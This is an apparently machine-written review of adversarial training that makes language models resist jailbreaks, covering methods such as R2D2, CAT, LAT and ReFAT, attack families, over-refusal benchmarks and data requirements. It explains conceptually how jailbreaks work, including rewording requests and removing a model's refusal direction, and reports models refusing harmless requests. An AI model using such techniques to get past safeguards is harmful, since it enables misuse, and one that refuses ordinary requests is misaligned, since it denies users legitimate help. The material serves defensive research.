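# How many harmful prompts adversarial training needs to make language models resist jailbreaks, and attempts to use fewer

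## Jailbreaks, refusal training and adversarial training

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, and some of what it learns could help people do harm. Developers therefore train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards".

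Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, wrote the idea down formally. Let $G$ be a harmful goal, $P$ a prompt, $\mathrm{LLM}(P)$ the model's answer to it, and $\mathrm{JUDGE}$ a function that returns True if the answer serves the goal. The attacker's task is to

$$\text{find } P \text{ such that } \mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P), G) = \text{True}.$$

$P$ can be any sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), of any length, readable or not. The developer has to worry about every such sequence, because an attacker needs only one that works.

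That one is much harder to find in some models than in others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and a universal jailbreak for either would cost an estimated 14,000 dollars or more. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under 300 dollars. Deployed products also have separate filters, such as the classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside Fable 5, so these figures reflect more than the model's training, which usually starts with refusals.

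### Refusal training

Refusal training is fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a comparatively small set of examples) on harmful requests paired with refusals. For example, the prompt might be "Tell me how to steal my neighbour's bike" and the target answer "Sorry, I can't help with that." Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of the target answer, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. Developers usually mix in ordinary requests with helpful answers, such as how to repair a bike, because a model trained only on refusals could learn to refuse everything.

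The training set can be very small. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses 80 harmful behaviours, paired in rotation with eight short refusals, and 80 harmless instructions with helpful answers. In this field, a "behaviour" is one distinct harmful request, however it is worded.

*Jailbroken* (2023) traced the failures of safety training to two causes. The first is competing objectives. The model has learned both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. The model learns its general abilities from a much wider range of text than its refusals, so it can understand a request in forms it never learned to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes this as safety training overfitting to the patterns in its limited examples. For instance, models that refuse a request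 can answer it when it is rephrased in the past tense. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) attributes this mainly to how far past-tense prompts are from the refusal examples. Fine-tuning on past-tense examples taught a model to refuse them too.

### The min-max objective

Adversarial training tries to get ahead of the attacker by making each training example harder before the model learns from it. The standard formulation comes from work on image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set the goal as

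$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, and $L$ a loss that grows as the network gets the label more wrong. The alteration $\delta$ comes from a set $S$ of permitted changes, here those too small to alter what a person would see. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even after that change. In practice this means replacing each image by its altered version and then training as usual. The formula is attractive because if the loss is small for every change in $S$, no attack within $S$ can succeed. This guarantee is hard to achieve. Against the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried, their best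 network kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs.

Someone attacking a language model usually wants something more specific than a wrong output. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses triples of a harmful prompt $x$, a refusal $y$, and a harmful answer $\hat{y}$ of the kind an attacker wants. Here $f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to $\hat{y}$ given $x$. One training step goes as follows.

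The weights stay fixed at first, and a search looks for the alteration that most favours the harmful answer:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta\in T(x)} \log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta).$$

In the gnome example, $\hat{y}$ might begin "Sure, here is how to take it". Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, alters the vectors of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model. The search computes the direction in which a small shift of those vectors would make $\hat{y}$ more probable, shifts them that way, and repeats, staying within the permitted region $T(x)$. Training then holds the alteration $\delta^{*}$ fixed and changes the weights so that the model refuses even the altered prompt. The search runs against the updated model at the next step.

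The alteration can also be made to the text itself, as Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) did in *HarmBench*. This is closest to what a real attacker does, but it is slow. They estimated that building one altered prompt from scratch took 20 minutes on a powerful graphics processor. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead alters the model's internal activations, the intermediate results it computes between prompt and answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) developed a targeted form of LAT in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. The alterations seem to matter wherever they are made. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model with one of their losses but without the alterations, the model became no more robust.

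### Toward loss, away loss and retain set

The weight update combines two aims, which Mazeika and colleagues named the "toward" and "away" losses. The toward loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable, and the away loss falls as the harmful answer becomes less probable. In the form that Xhonneux and colleagues use,

$$L_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^{*}), \qquad L_{\text{away}} = \log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^{*}).$$

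Suppose the search has led the model to give the refusal a probability of 0.3 and the harmful answer 0.6. (These figures are invented, and real probabilities of whole answers are far smaller.) The toward loss is then 1.20 and the away loss is −0.51. An update that raises the refusal's probability to 0.5 and lowers the harmful answer's to 0.4 reduces the toward loss to 0.69 and the away loss to −0.92.

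The exact form of the away loss matters. Mazeika and colleagues had used $-\log(1-f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^{*}))$, which levels off at zero once the harmful answer is improbable. Xhonneux and colleagues tried that version and could not find a model that was both robust and useful. Their own version has no lower bound, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the harmful answer's probability approaches zero. They also added cut-offs to both losses to keep training from over-optimising either.

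Neither loss gives the model any reason to stay helpful. The cheapest way to satisfy both is to refuse every prompt, and Mazeika and colleagues added a third term to prevent this degenerate outcome. It uses a retain set, a collection of harmless examples that training mixes in to preserve the model's usefulness. Their version trains the model to reproduce good answers to ordinary requests. Sheshadri and colleagues, in their work on Llama 3, instead penalised any drift from the original model's predictions on harmless prompts, and generally got better performance that way. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

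$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{ret}}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $\theta_0$ are the weights before adversarial training and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ret}}$ is the retain set.

Models trained with a retain set can still refuse harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model trained by Mazeika and colleagues refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The harmful training prompts were mostly blunt commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse blunt commands. Harmful requests showed the same pattern, so the model refused some harmless requests and answered some harmful ones.

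### Empirical and population robust risk

Two averages make this kind of failure precise. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, start from the worst-case loss on a single example, $\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)$, which is the loss after the most damaging permitted alteration. The empirical robust risk is its average over the $n$ examples in the training set:

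$$R_{\text{emp}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_{\text{rob}}(x_i,y_i;\theta).$$

The population robust risk is its average over the whole distribution $q$ for which those examples stand:

$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big].$$

For jailbreaks, Hu and colleagues take the relevant distribution to be natural language restricted to harmful answers and the prompts that would naturally lead to them.

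Training can lower only the first average, and the search for alterations tries only prompts close to those already in the training set. If people can ask for the same harmful help in wordings very different from all of those prompts, the model may do almost perfectly on its training set and still fail on much of $q$.

### How researchers measure robustness and over-refusal

Nobody can compute the population risk of a real model, so researchers estimate robustness by attacking it. The usual figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. If $x_i$ is the attacking prompt for behaviour $b_i$, $f(x_i)$ the model's answer, and $c$ a classifier that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then over $N$ attempts

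$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i), b_i\big).$$

The classifier, or judge, is normally another language model. The choice of judge matters because *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that the ranking of models depended on how success was measured. Mazeika and colleagues count a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even if, for example, the resulting code does not run, which separates a model's willingness from its skill. Hu and colleagues also report a figure that is stricter on the defender, where a behaviour counts as broken if any of several attacks succeeds.

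Most of the harmful requests in this literature come from two collections, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. HarmBench contains 510 behaviours, 400 of them text-only, with 100 set aside for development and 410 for testing. JailbreakBench contains 100 behaviours in ten categories of misuse, and each behaviour has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. Chao and colleagues took 27% of JailbreakBench's harmful behaviours from HarmBench and a related competition, so training and test requests could overlap when a model is trained on HarmBench and tested on JailbreakBench.

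A low ASR is of little use if the model also over-refuses, meaning that it refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attributed this to oversensitivity to particular words.

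In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) judged XSTest too easy for newer models. They generated 80,000 safe prompts that models may wrongly refuse, including about 1,000 especially hard ones, and 600 toxic prompts to detect models that answer everything. Across 32 models, those that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. XSTest is still hard enough for adversarially trained models, at least small ones. Hu and colleagues found that continuous adversarial training lowered the compliance of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on XSTest from 66% to 46%. Work on plain refusal training, such as *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), also reports results on both harmful and safe prompts.

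### The recurring attacks

Four families of attack recur in these tests:

- optimised suffixes, strings of tokens, often gibberish, that a program tunes against a particular model and appends to a request;
- attacker models, which read the target's replies and revise the prompt accordingly;
- random variation, which tries many haphazard variants of one prompt;
- natural rewrites, which put the request in other ordinary words, for example in another tense or language, with its aim unchanged.

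Hu and colleagues distinguish prompts that exploit the quirks of one model, as most optimised suffixes do, from prompts that would naturally lead to a harmful answer. The second kind tend to work on many models, because the models learned from much the same text.

Robustness to one family of attacks does not guarantee robustness to another. Mazeika and colleagues found that training against optimised suffixes helped much less against attacker models. Each of the 33 models they compared was weak against at least one of the 18 attacks. A fair test should also include adaptive attacks, which the tester designs or optimises against the particular defence. Chao and colleagues point out that prompts borrowed from attacks on undefended models give only a lower bound on the worst case.

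The attacks that still work against the strongest models are also mostly adaptive. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises almost always failed, and most successes came from attacks that adapt over repeated attempts. On the two attack families that all three models faced, the attack success rate was 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for the older Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest.

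Teaching a model to refuse plainly worded harmful requests seems to take little data. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) used 200 harmful queries among 2,000 training pairs, citing earlier evidence that a small amount of safety data makes a model much less harmful. Adversarial training often uses thousands of harmful prompts, and the resulting models can still comply when a harmful request is reworded in an ordinary way. Why does robustness take so many harmful prompts, and could fewer be enough?

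## How many prompts the main methods use

When researchers say that adversarial training takes "thousands of examples", they can mean any of five quantities:

- distinct behaviours, such as stealing a neighbour's bike;
- wordings of each behaviour, since the same request can come as a command, a polite question or a sentence in another language;
- adversarial versions, which the training procedure makes as it runs;
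- harmless examples in the retain set;
- computation, usually counted as the number of times the model has to run.

The numbers of behaviours, wordings and adversarial versions can differ widely. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) used one dataset of 8,800 harmful prompts that contains only 440 distinct requests, each disguised in 20 ways. A method that creates new adversarial versions at every update can make tens of thousands of them from about a thousand requests. Researchers have to collect or generate the behaviours and wordings in advance, while making the adversarial versions requires only computation. The first large savings in this field were in computation, and the methods that achieved them still trained on a thousand or more harmful prompts.

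### The attempt that failed

In 2023 it was unclear whether adversarial training could work for chat models. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tried it as one of several defences against optimised suffixes. The main obstacle was the amount of computation each attack required. In image recognition, one to five gradient computations are enough to find a damaging alteration, but finding a single suffix for a language model took thousands of runs of the model and could occupy several graphics processors for hours.

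Jain and colleagues therefore left out the inner maximisation, the step that attacks the model during training. They trained the model to refuse prompts that people had written earlier while trying to make a different model misbehave. They called this refusal training only approximately adversarial.

They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on ordinary instructions, but 20% of the time they drew a harmful prompt paired with a refusal. Attacks using optimised suffixes succeeded 96% of the time with or without the harmful prompts. When they started from a model that could already follow instructions, the success rate of plain harmful requests fell from 95% to 89%, but suffix attacks still succeeded 95% of the time.

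They also tried pushing the model away from the harmful answers as well as toward refusals. The model then answered most prompts by repeating "cannot" or "harm". Reducing the share of harmful prompts to 10% or 5% did not help, and the model repeated a single token over and over. Training on harmful prompts alone quickly produced a model that refused everything.

This failure is weak evidence about how much data robustness requires. The red-team collection was large, but its prompts looked nothing like optimised suffixes and did not adapt to the model during training. Jain and colleagues concluded that adversarial training lacked a fast, strong way to search for attacks.

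### R2D2 and the cost of altering text

Mazeika and colleagues got adversarial training to work the following year, with a method called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). It trains the model to refuse harmful requests that end in optimised suffixes. To improve a suffix, the search uses gradients to pick promising token changes, tries hundreds of them, and keeps the best. R2D2 saves some computation by keeping a pool of adversarial prompts and improving them as the model changes, instead of building each one from scratch.

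It was still very expensive. Xhonneux and colleagues worked out the cost from the settings that Mazeika and colleagues published with their code. They counted forward passes, in which the model processes an input, and backward passes, which compute how a change to the input or the weights would affect the loss. Their calculation can be written as

$$C = T\,\big[\,2\,(b_{\text{ret}} + 2\,b_{\text{harm}}) + A\,b_{\text{harm}}\,\big].$$

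Here $T$ is the number of weight updates, $b_{\text{ret}}$ and $b_{\text{harm}}$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful prompts in each update, and $A$ is the number of passes needed to alter one harmful prompt. The first factor of 2 accounts for the forward and backward passes each loss needs. Harmful prompts count double because they enter both the toward and the away loss.

R2D2 makes 2,000 updates, each using 224 harmless and 32 harmful prompts. Searching for a suffix to add to one harmful prompt takes 2,570 passes through the model. The full training run takes about 166 million passes, more than 99% of them for these searches. Xhonneux and colleagues timed one update of a 7-billion-parameter model at 1,568 seconds on a single data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, the full run would take 36 days.

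The formula does not include the number of distinct harmful prompts. The product $T\,b_{\text{harm}}$, which is 64,000 for R2D2, counts how many times training draws a harmful prompt, including repeats. A method can therefore use hundreds of times less compute with the same set of prompts.

### CAT and CAPO

CAT alters token vectors instead of text, so it can follow the gradient directly and doesn't need to test hundreds of substitutions. Finding an alteration takes ten search steps, each with one forward and one backward pass.

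Xhonneux and colleagues also introduced CAPO, a variant that does without a retain set. CAPO compares the model in training, with weights $\theta$, to the original model, with weights $\theta_0$. For a harmful prompt $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat{y}$, it computes

$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^{*})}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^{*})}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y}\mid x)}, \qquad L_{\text{CAPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

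The first term measures how much more probable the refusal is than under the original model, and the second measures the same for the harmful answer. Their difference $h$ is how far the model has shifted toward refusing. The loss is smallest when $h = 1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.25$, the target is $h = 2$, so the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer should be about 7.4 times what they were originally. The loss penalises shifts larger than the target as well as smaller ones. Unlike plain toward and away losses, it therefore stops pushing the model once the target is reached, which keeps the model from drifting into refusing every prompt.

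The three methods compare as follows.

| | Updates ($T$) | Harmful prompts per update ($b_{\text{harm}}$) | Harmless prompts per update ($b_{\text{ret}}$) | Passes per alteration ($A$) | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2,000 | 32 | 224 | 2,570 | 165,632,000 |
| CAT | 780 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 234,000 |
| CAPO | 360 | 64 | 0 | 20 | 552,960 |

Xhonneux and colleagues advertise a computational saving of 299 times over R2D2, which is the figure for CAPO. Their own totals give a saving of about 708 times for CAT. For both methods, a factor of 128.5 comes from using less computation to alter each prompt. The rest comes mainly from shorter training, since CAT draws a harmful prompt 6,240 times and R2D2 64,000 times.

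Both methods use the harmful requests that Mazeika and colleagues had assembled for adversarial training. CAT draws 6,240 harmful prompts over five complete passes through its data, which implies about 1,250 distinct prompts. CAPO draws 23,040 over 20 complete passes, which implies about 1,150. Each prompt yields only five adversarial versions in CAT and 20 in CAPO. CAPO may not need all ten steps of search. With a single step, it reduced the success of optimised suffixes against a small Gemma model by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 points with ten.

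In tests on 40 HarmBench behaviours, robustness to altered vectors carried over to attacks written in real text, but unevenly. On a Mistral model, CAT cut the success rate of optimised suffixes from 87.5% to 17.5%, but that of PAIR, an attacker model, only from 90% to 77.5%. On Phi-3-mini, CAT made no difference to PAIR's success rate, while CAPO stopped every attempt by PAIR and two other attacks.

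The model trained with R2D2, which refused "Tell me a story", answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests that Xhonneux and colleagues wrote in the same blunt style. The Mistral model trained with CAT answered all 40, but it still gave harmful answers to 15% of the harmful requests that the researchers had reworded politely. Two datasets of a thousand prompts each can differ in how many styles those prompts cover.

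### Targeted LAT and where its prompts came from

Targeted LAT searches for changes to the internal activations that make a particular harmful answer more probable, whereas the older, untargeted form only made the refusal less probable. Sheshadri and colleagues altered the activations at four layers spread through the network, and also altered the token vectors, as in CAT.

They counted passes in the same way as Xhonneux and colleagues. Targeted LAT needed nine times as many passes as plain refusal training, and R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many, which is over 700 times as many as LAT. R2D2 used only about 36 times as many hours of processor time as LAT, probably because a count of passes doesn't reflect how many of them the hardware can run in parallel.

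LAT also needed harmful prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues had a Mistral model write them, giving it examples from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. They discarded very short and very long prompts, grouped the rest by similarity, and kept one from each group, which makes it more likely that different prompts ask for different behaviours. A second model then wrote a harmful answer to each prompt, and a third wrote a refusal.

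A later paper, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), puts the resulting dataset at 4,947 harmful prompts and 165,297 harmless ones. That paper presents its own method, which trains on 66 statements about personality. Sheshadri and colleagues gave no totals to check these numbers against.

Merzouk and colleagues write that LAT trains on HarmBench and that its HarmBench results therefore make it look better than it is. This is most likely a mistake, because Sheshadri and colleagues describe their procedure in detail, and it starts from AdvBench. HarmBench also has only 400 text behaviours, and even the separate training collection that CAT uses has about 1,200. Neither could supply 4,947 different prompts.

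A milder form of the problem remains, because AdvBench and HarmBench share some requests. For this reason, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, chose test requests from AdvBench that were not also in HarmBench. A dataset expanded from AdvBench could contain requests very similar to HarmBench's test behaviours. LAT's HarmBench scores are therefore weaker evidence of how it handles entirely new kinds of harm than they would be if the two collections were unrelated.

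LAT's results also show that resistance to jailbreaks depends a lot on how training uses its prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues compared LAT with plain refusal training on the same data, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. PAIR succeeded 8.9% of the time against the original model, 14.3% after refusal training and 3.3% after LAT. Refusal training had apparently made the model slightly easier to attack with PAIR.

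The large retain set of 165,297 harmless conversations did not reliably prevent over-refusal. The Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues trained answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones. Merzouk and colleagues applied LAT to Qwen3-8B and tested it on OR-Bench's hard set of safe but alarming prompts. The original model refused 53% of them, and the LAT version refused 99%. These results do not contradict each other, because the models differed and so did the difficulty of the tests.

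### ReFAT and the refusal direction

CAT and LAT search for a new alteration for every harmful prompt. ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training), the method of Yu and colleagues, uses one alteration for all of them. It rests on the discovery that chat models represent the harmfulness of a request largely along a single direction in their internal activations. Let $\mathbf{h}(x)$ be the activations at some layer after the model has read prompt $x$. The refusal direction at that layer is the difference between two averages:

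$$\mathbf{r} = \operatorname*{mean}_{x\,\in\,\text{harmful}} \mathbf{h}(x) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x\,\in\,\text{harmless}} \mathbf{h}(x).$$

To remove it from a prompt's activations, one subtracts the part that points along $\mathbf{r}$. With $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ for the same direction scaled to length 1, that is

$$\mathbf{h}'(x) = \mathbf{h}(x) - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{h}(x).$$

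After this the model can no longer use its most obvious sign that a request is harmful.

Yu and colleagues argued that real jailbreaks do much the same thing. They compared the activations for harmful requests before and after four kinds of attack, including optimised suffixes and PAIR. All four shifted the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction, making harmful requests look more like harmless ones. When they restored the lost component along that direction while the model was answering, the attacks almost stopped working. This second result is stronger evidence because it shows that the shift helps cause the jailbreak.

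ReFAT trains the model to refuse harmful requests even when the refusal direction is removed from its activations. It removes the direction only during training, on a random share of the harmful examples, and otherwise trains on refusals as usual. Because the activations change as the model learns, ReFAT re-estimates the direction every four updates from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts.

Yu and colleagues' method requires 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per training example on average, compared with 11 of each for CAT and LAT. They report that R2D2 requires 1,700 times as much computation as their method. That ratio matches a count of forward passes only, and it falls to about 1,000 when backward passes are included.

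The number of prompts stayed in the thousands. Yu and colleagues used 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, sampled from the dataset made for circuit breakers, a method that trains against harmful answers. They added 150 safe prompts that sound alarming, taken from XSTest. The model answered 97.6% of XSTest's other 100 safe prompts, which is a good result, but it had trained on prompts from the same collection.

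The 5,000 harmful prompts did little on their own. Yu and colleagues ran ordinary refusal training on the same data, with these success rates for two attacks on three versions of each model:

| | PAIR | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 29.9% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3, refusal training | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| Llama 3, ReFAT | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Mistral, original | 69.7% | 63.5% |
| Mistral, refusal training | 43.4% | 57.5% |
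| Mistral, ReFAT | 21.8% | 16.6% |

Refusal training helped Mistral, which had much weaker safeguards to begin with, and left Llama 3 where it was. The alteration improved both.

Some of the suffixes that still worked against models trained with ReFAT led them to answer in Italian or in slangy English. The harmless prompts used to define the refusal direction were ordinary English instructions, and the direction seems to capture harmfulness less well for other kinds of text. Yu and colleagues suggested computing it from a more linguistically varied set of prompts, which would require greater variety more than a larger number of prompts.

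### The range in 2026

Recent methods differ even more in the amount of data they use. In *MAGIC*, which is at the upper end, Wen and colleagues train two language models against each other, an attacker that rewrites harmful requests and a defender that has to refuse them. One model learns from reward while the other stays fixed, then they swap. The defender earns reward for safe answers and loses it for refusing harmless requests, which partly serves the purpose of a retain set. The attacker earns reward mostly when the defender fails.

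An ordinary chat model makes a poor attacker because it often refuses to rewrite harmful requests. Wen and colleagues therefore first trained the attacker on 8,800 disguised versions of the 440 requests and on 20,000 harmless prompts. The main phase used 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless prompts, all plainly worded, which the attacker rewrote during training. The attacker learned to combine disguises in ways that its initial training had not included, so the defender trained on an open-ended variety of wordings as well as a large number of requests.

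At the lower end, *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 harmful requests and one adversarial version of each. The method is for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and it has two stages. In the first, an attacking agent rewrites each request until it breaks a strong teacher model. In the second, the teacher explains the jailbreak's real aim, how that aim was hidden, and how to recognise such a prompt, and then writes a refusal. A smaller student model learns from the 1,000 jailbreaks with their explanations and refusals.

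Unlike the adversarial training described so far, this method attacks the teacher rather than the student, and the attacks are finished before the student starts to learn. The method also moves much of the work into preparing the data. The agent had up to 20 rounds for each request and kept trying on those where it had not yet succeeded.

Shen and colleagues compared the result with five other ways of making reasoning models safer. The student was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and they averaged the attack success rate over four collections of harmful prompts.

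| Training data | Examples | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 66.7% |
| SafeChain | 1,000 | 70.5% |
| SafePath | 400 | 65.4% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 46.9% |
| ThinkSafe | 1,000 | 31.3% |
| Direct refusals | 1,000 | 27.4% |
| Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment | 1,000 | 6.7% |

Five of these training sets have the same number of examples, but success rates with them range from 6.7% to 70.5%. The comparison with STAR-1 is especially informative because Shen and colleagues took their 1,000 starting requests from it. Their version lowered the success rate from 46.9% to 6.7%. They turned the requests into successful jailbreaks and added explanations of the attack to the answers, but the table alone doesn't show which change helped more. The student did about as well as the original model on mathematics and science questions, averaging 65.2% against 64.7%.

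### Is there a minimum number of behaviours?

The counts for the methods that train on harmful prompts range from 1,000 to 15,000.

| Method | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | about 1,200 | about 8,500 | 5 per prompt |
| CAPO | about 1,200 | none | 20 per prompt |
| Targeted LAT | 4,947 | 165,297 | made at each update |
| ReFAT | 5,000 | 5,150 | one shared direction, updated regularly |
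| MAGIC (main phase) | 15,000 | 15,000 | rewritten by the attacker during training |
| Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment | 1,000 | none | 1 per prompt, made before training |

This table isn't good evidence of a trend, because the methods train different models and their developers tested them with different attacks and judges. Researchers also tend to use whatever dataset is available. CAT uses about 1,200 harmful prompts because an existing dataset had that many, and ReFAT uses 5,000 because Yu and colleagues chose to sample that many from a dataset made for another method.

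Finding a minimum would take a different experiment, one that trains the same model by the same method on, say, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 behaviours, with the same number of wordings per behaviour and the same retain set. A careful study would also try two lengths of training. If CAT made its usual 780 updates with 120 harmful prompts, the model would see each prompt about 50 times instead of the current five, and might memorise them. If the model still saw each prompt five times, it would get only a tenth of the training.

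None of the main comparisons in these papers varies the number of behaviours in this way. Several instead keep the same harmful prompts and change how training uses them, as when Yu and colleagues compared ReFAT with refusal training. Those comparisons show that thousands of harmful prompts are not sufficient for robustness. They do not show whether thousands are necessary, or whether a few hundred would work as well with the right alterations or with more wordings of each, as in distributional adversarial training. Researchers have usually used thousands of harmful prompts, but none of these experiments measured how many adversarial training needs.

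## The view that robustness inherently needs more data

Researchers may use thousands of harmful prompts because no method can learn robustness from fewer. The best argument for this view comes from image classification. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that, in a simple setting, learning to classify correctly takes far more examples under attack than without one. No training method can remove this gap, because a small set of examples does not contain enough information.

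### The two-Gaussian model

The setting has two classes of points, and each point consists of $d$ numbers, like the pixel values of an image. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the point is

$$x = y\mu + \sigma g,$$

where $g$ is a vector of $d$ independent standard normal random numbers. The two classes form round clouds centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The learner does not know $\mu$ and has to work it out from $n$ labelled examples. Schmidt and colleagues gave $\mu$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, so that its coordinates are about 1 in size, and set the noise $\sigma$ to $c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$. In very high dimensions, the noise in each coordinate is therefore much larger than the signal.

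A single example is still enough for an error rate of at most 1%. The learner estimates $\mu$ as $w = y_1x_1$ and classifies a new point $x$ by the sign of the score $w\cdot x$, which is a sum over coordinates. The signal has the same sign in every coordinate, so it adds up to about $d$. The noise mostly cancels, leaving about $\sigma^2\sqrt{d} = c^2 d$, which is smaller than the signal when $c$ is small.

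Now suppose an attacker can change each coordinate of $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$. The best attack moves every coordinate in the direction that lowers the score, so the losses add up to $\varepsilon\sum_j |w_j|$. With one example, $w$ is mostly noise and its coordinates are about $\sigma$ in size, so the attacker can remove about $\varepsilon\sigma d$ from a score of about $d$. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in $w$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The loss due to noise then falls below $d$ once $n$ exceeds roughly $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

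This explains why $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples are enough, up to a constant. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that nearly as many are necessary. For all but very weak attacks, the number of examples needed for robustness satisfies

$$\frac{c_1}{\log d}\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d} \;\le\; n_{\text{robust}} \;\le\; c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Below the lower limit, every learning algorithm has a robust error of almost one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

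To prove the lower limit, Schmidt and colleagues draw $\mu$ at random, so the learner can only learn about it from the examples. Let $m$ be the best estimate of $\mu$ after $n$ examples. As far as the learner can tell, new points from the two classes come from clouds centred on $m$ and $-m$. When the examples are few and noisy, $m$ stays close to zero, and each of its coordinates is probably smaller than $\varepsilon$ in magnitude. The attacker can then subtract $m$ from points in the positive class and add it to points in the negative class. This centres both clouds on the origin, so no classifier can tell them apart. The same two shifts work against every classifier, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one it is facing.

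The gap widens with the number of dimensions. If $\varepsilon$ stays fixed and $d$ rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000, $\sqrt{d}$ rises from 100 to 1,000, so the number of examples sufficient for robustness grows tenfold, while the ordinary task still takes a single example. The lower limit on the number needed for robustness grows almost sevenfold, because of the logarithm.

### The gap in real images

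Schmidt and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a network adversarially until it classified the training images correctly even under attack. On new images it was right about 87% of the time without an attack and only 47% of the time with one. The network had enough capacity to fit the attacked training images, so its empirical robust risk was low, but its robustness did not carry over to new images, so its population robust risk was high.

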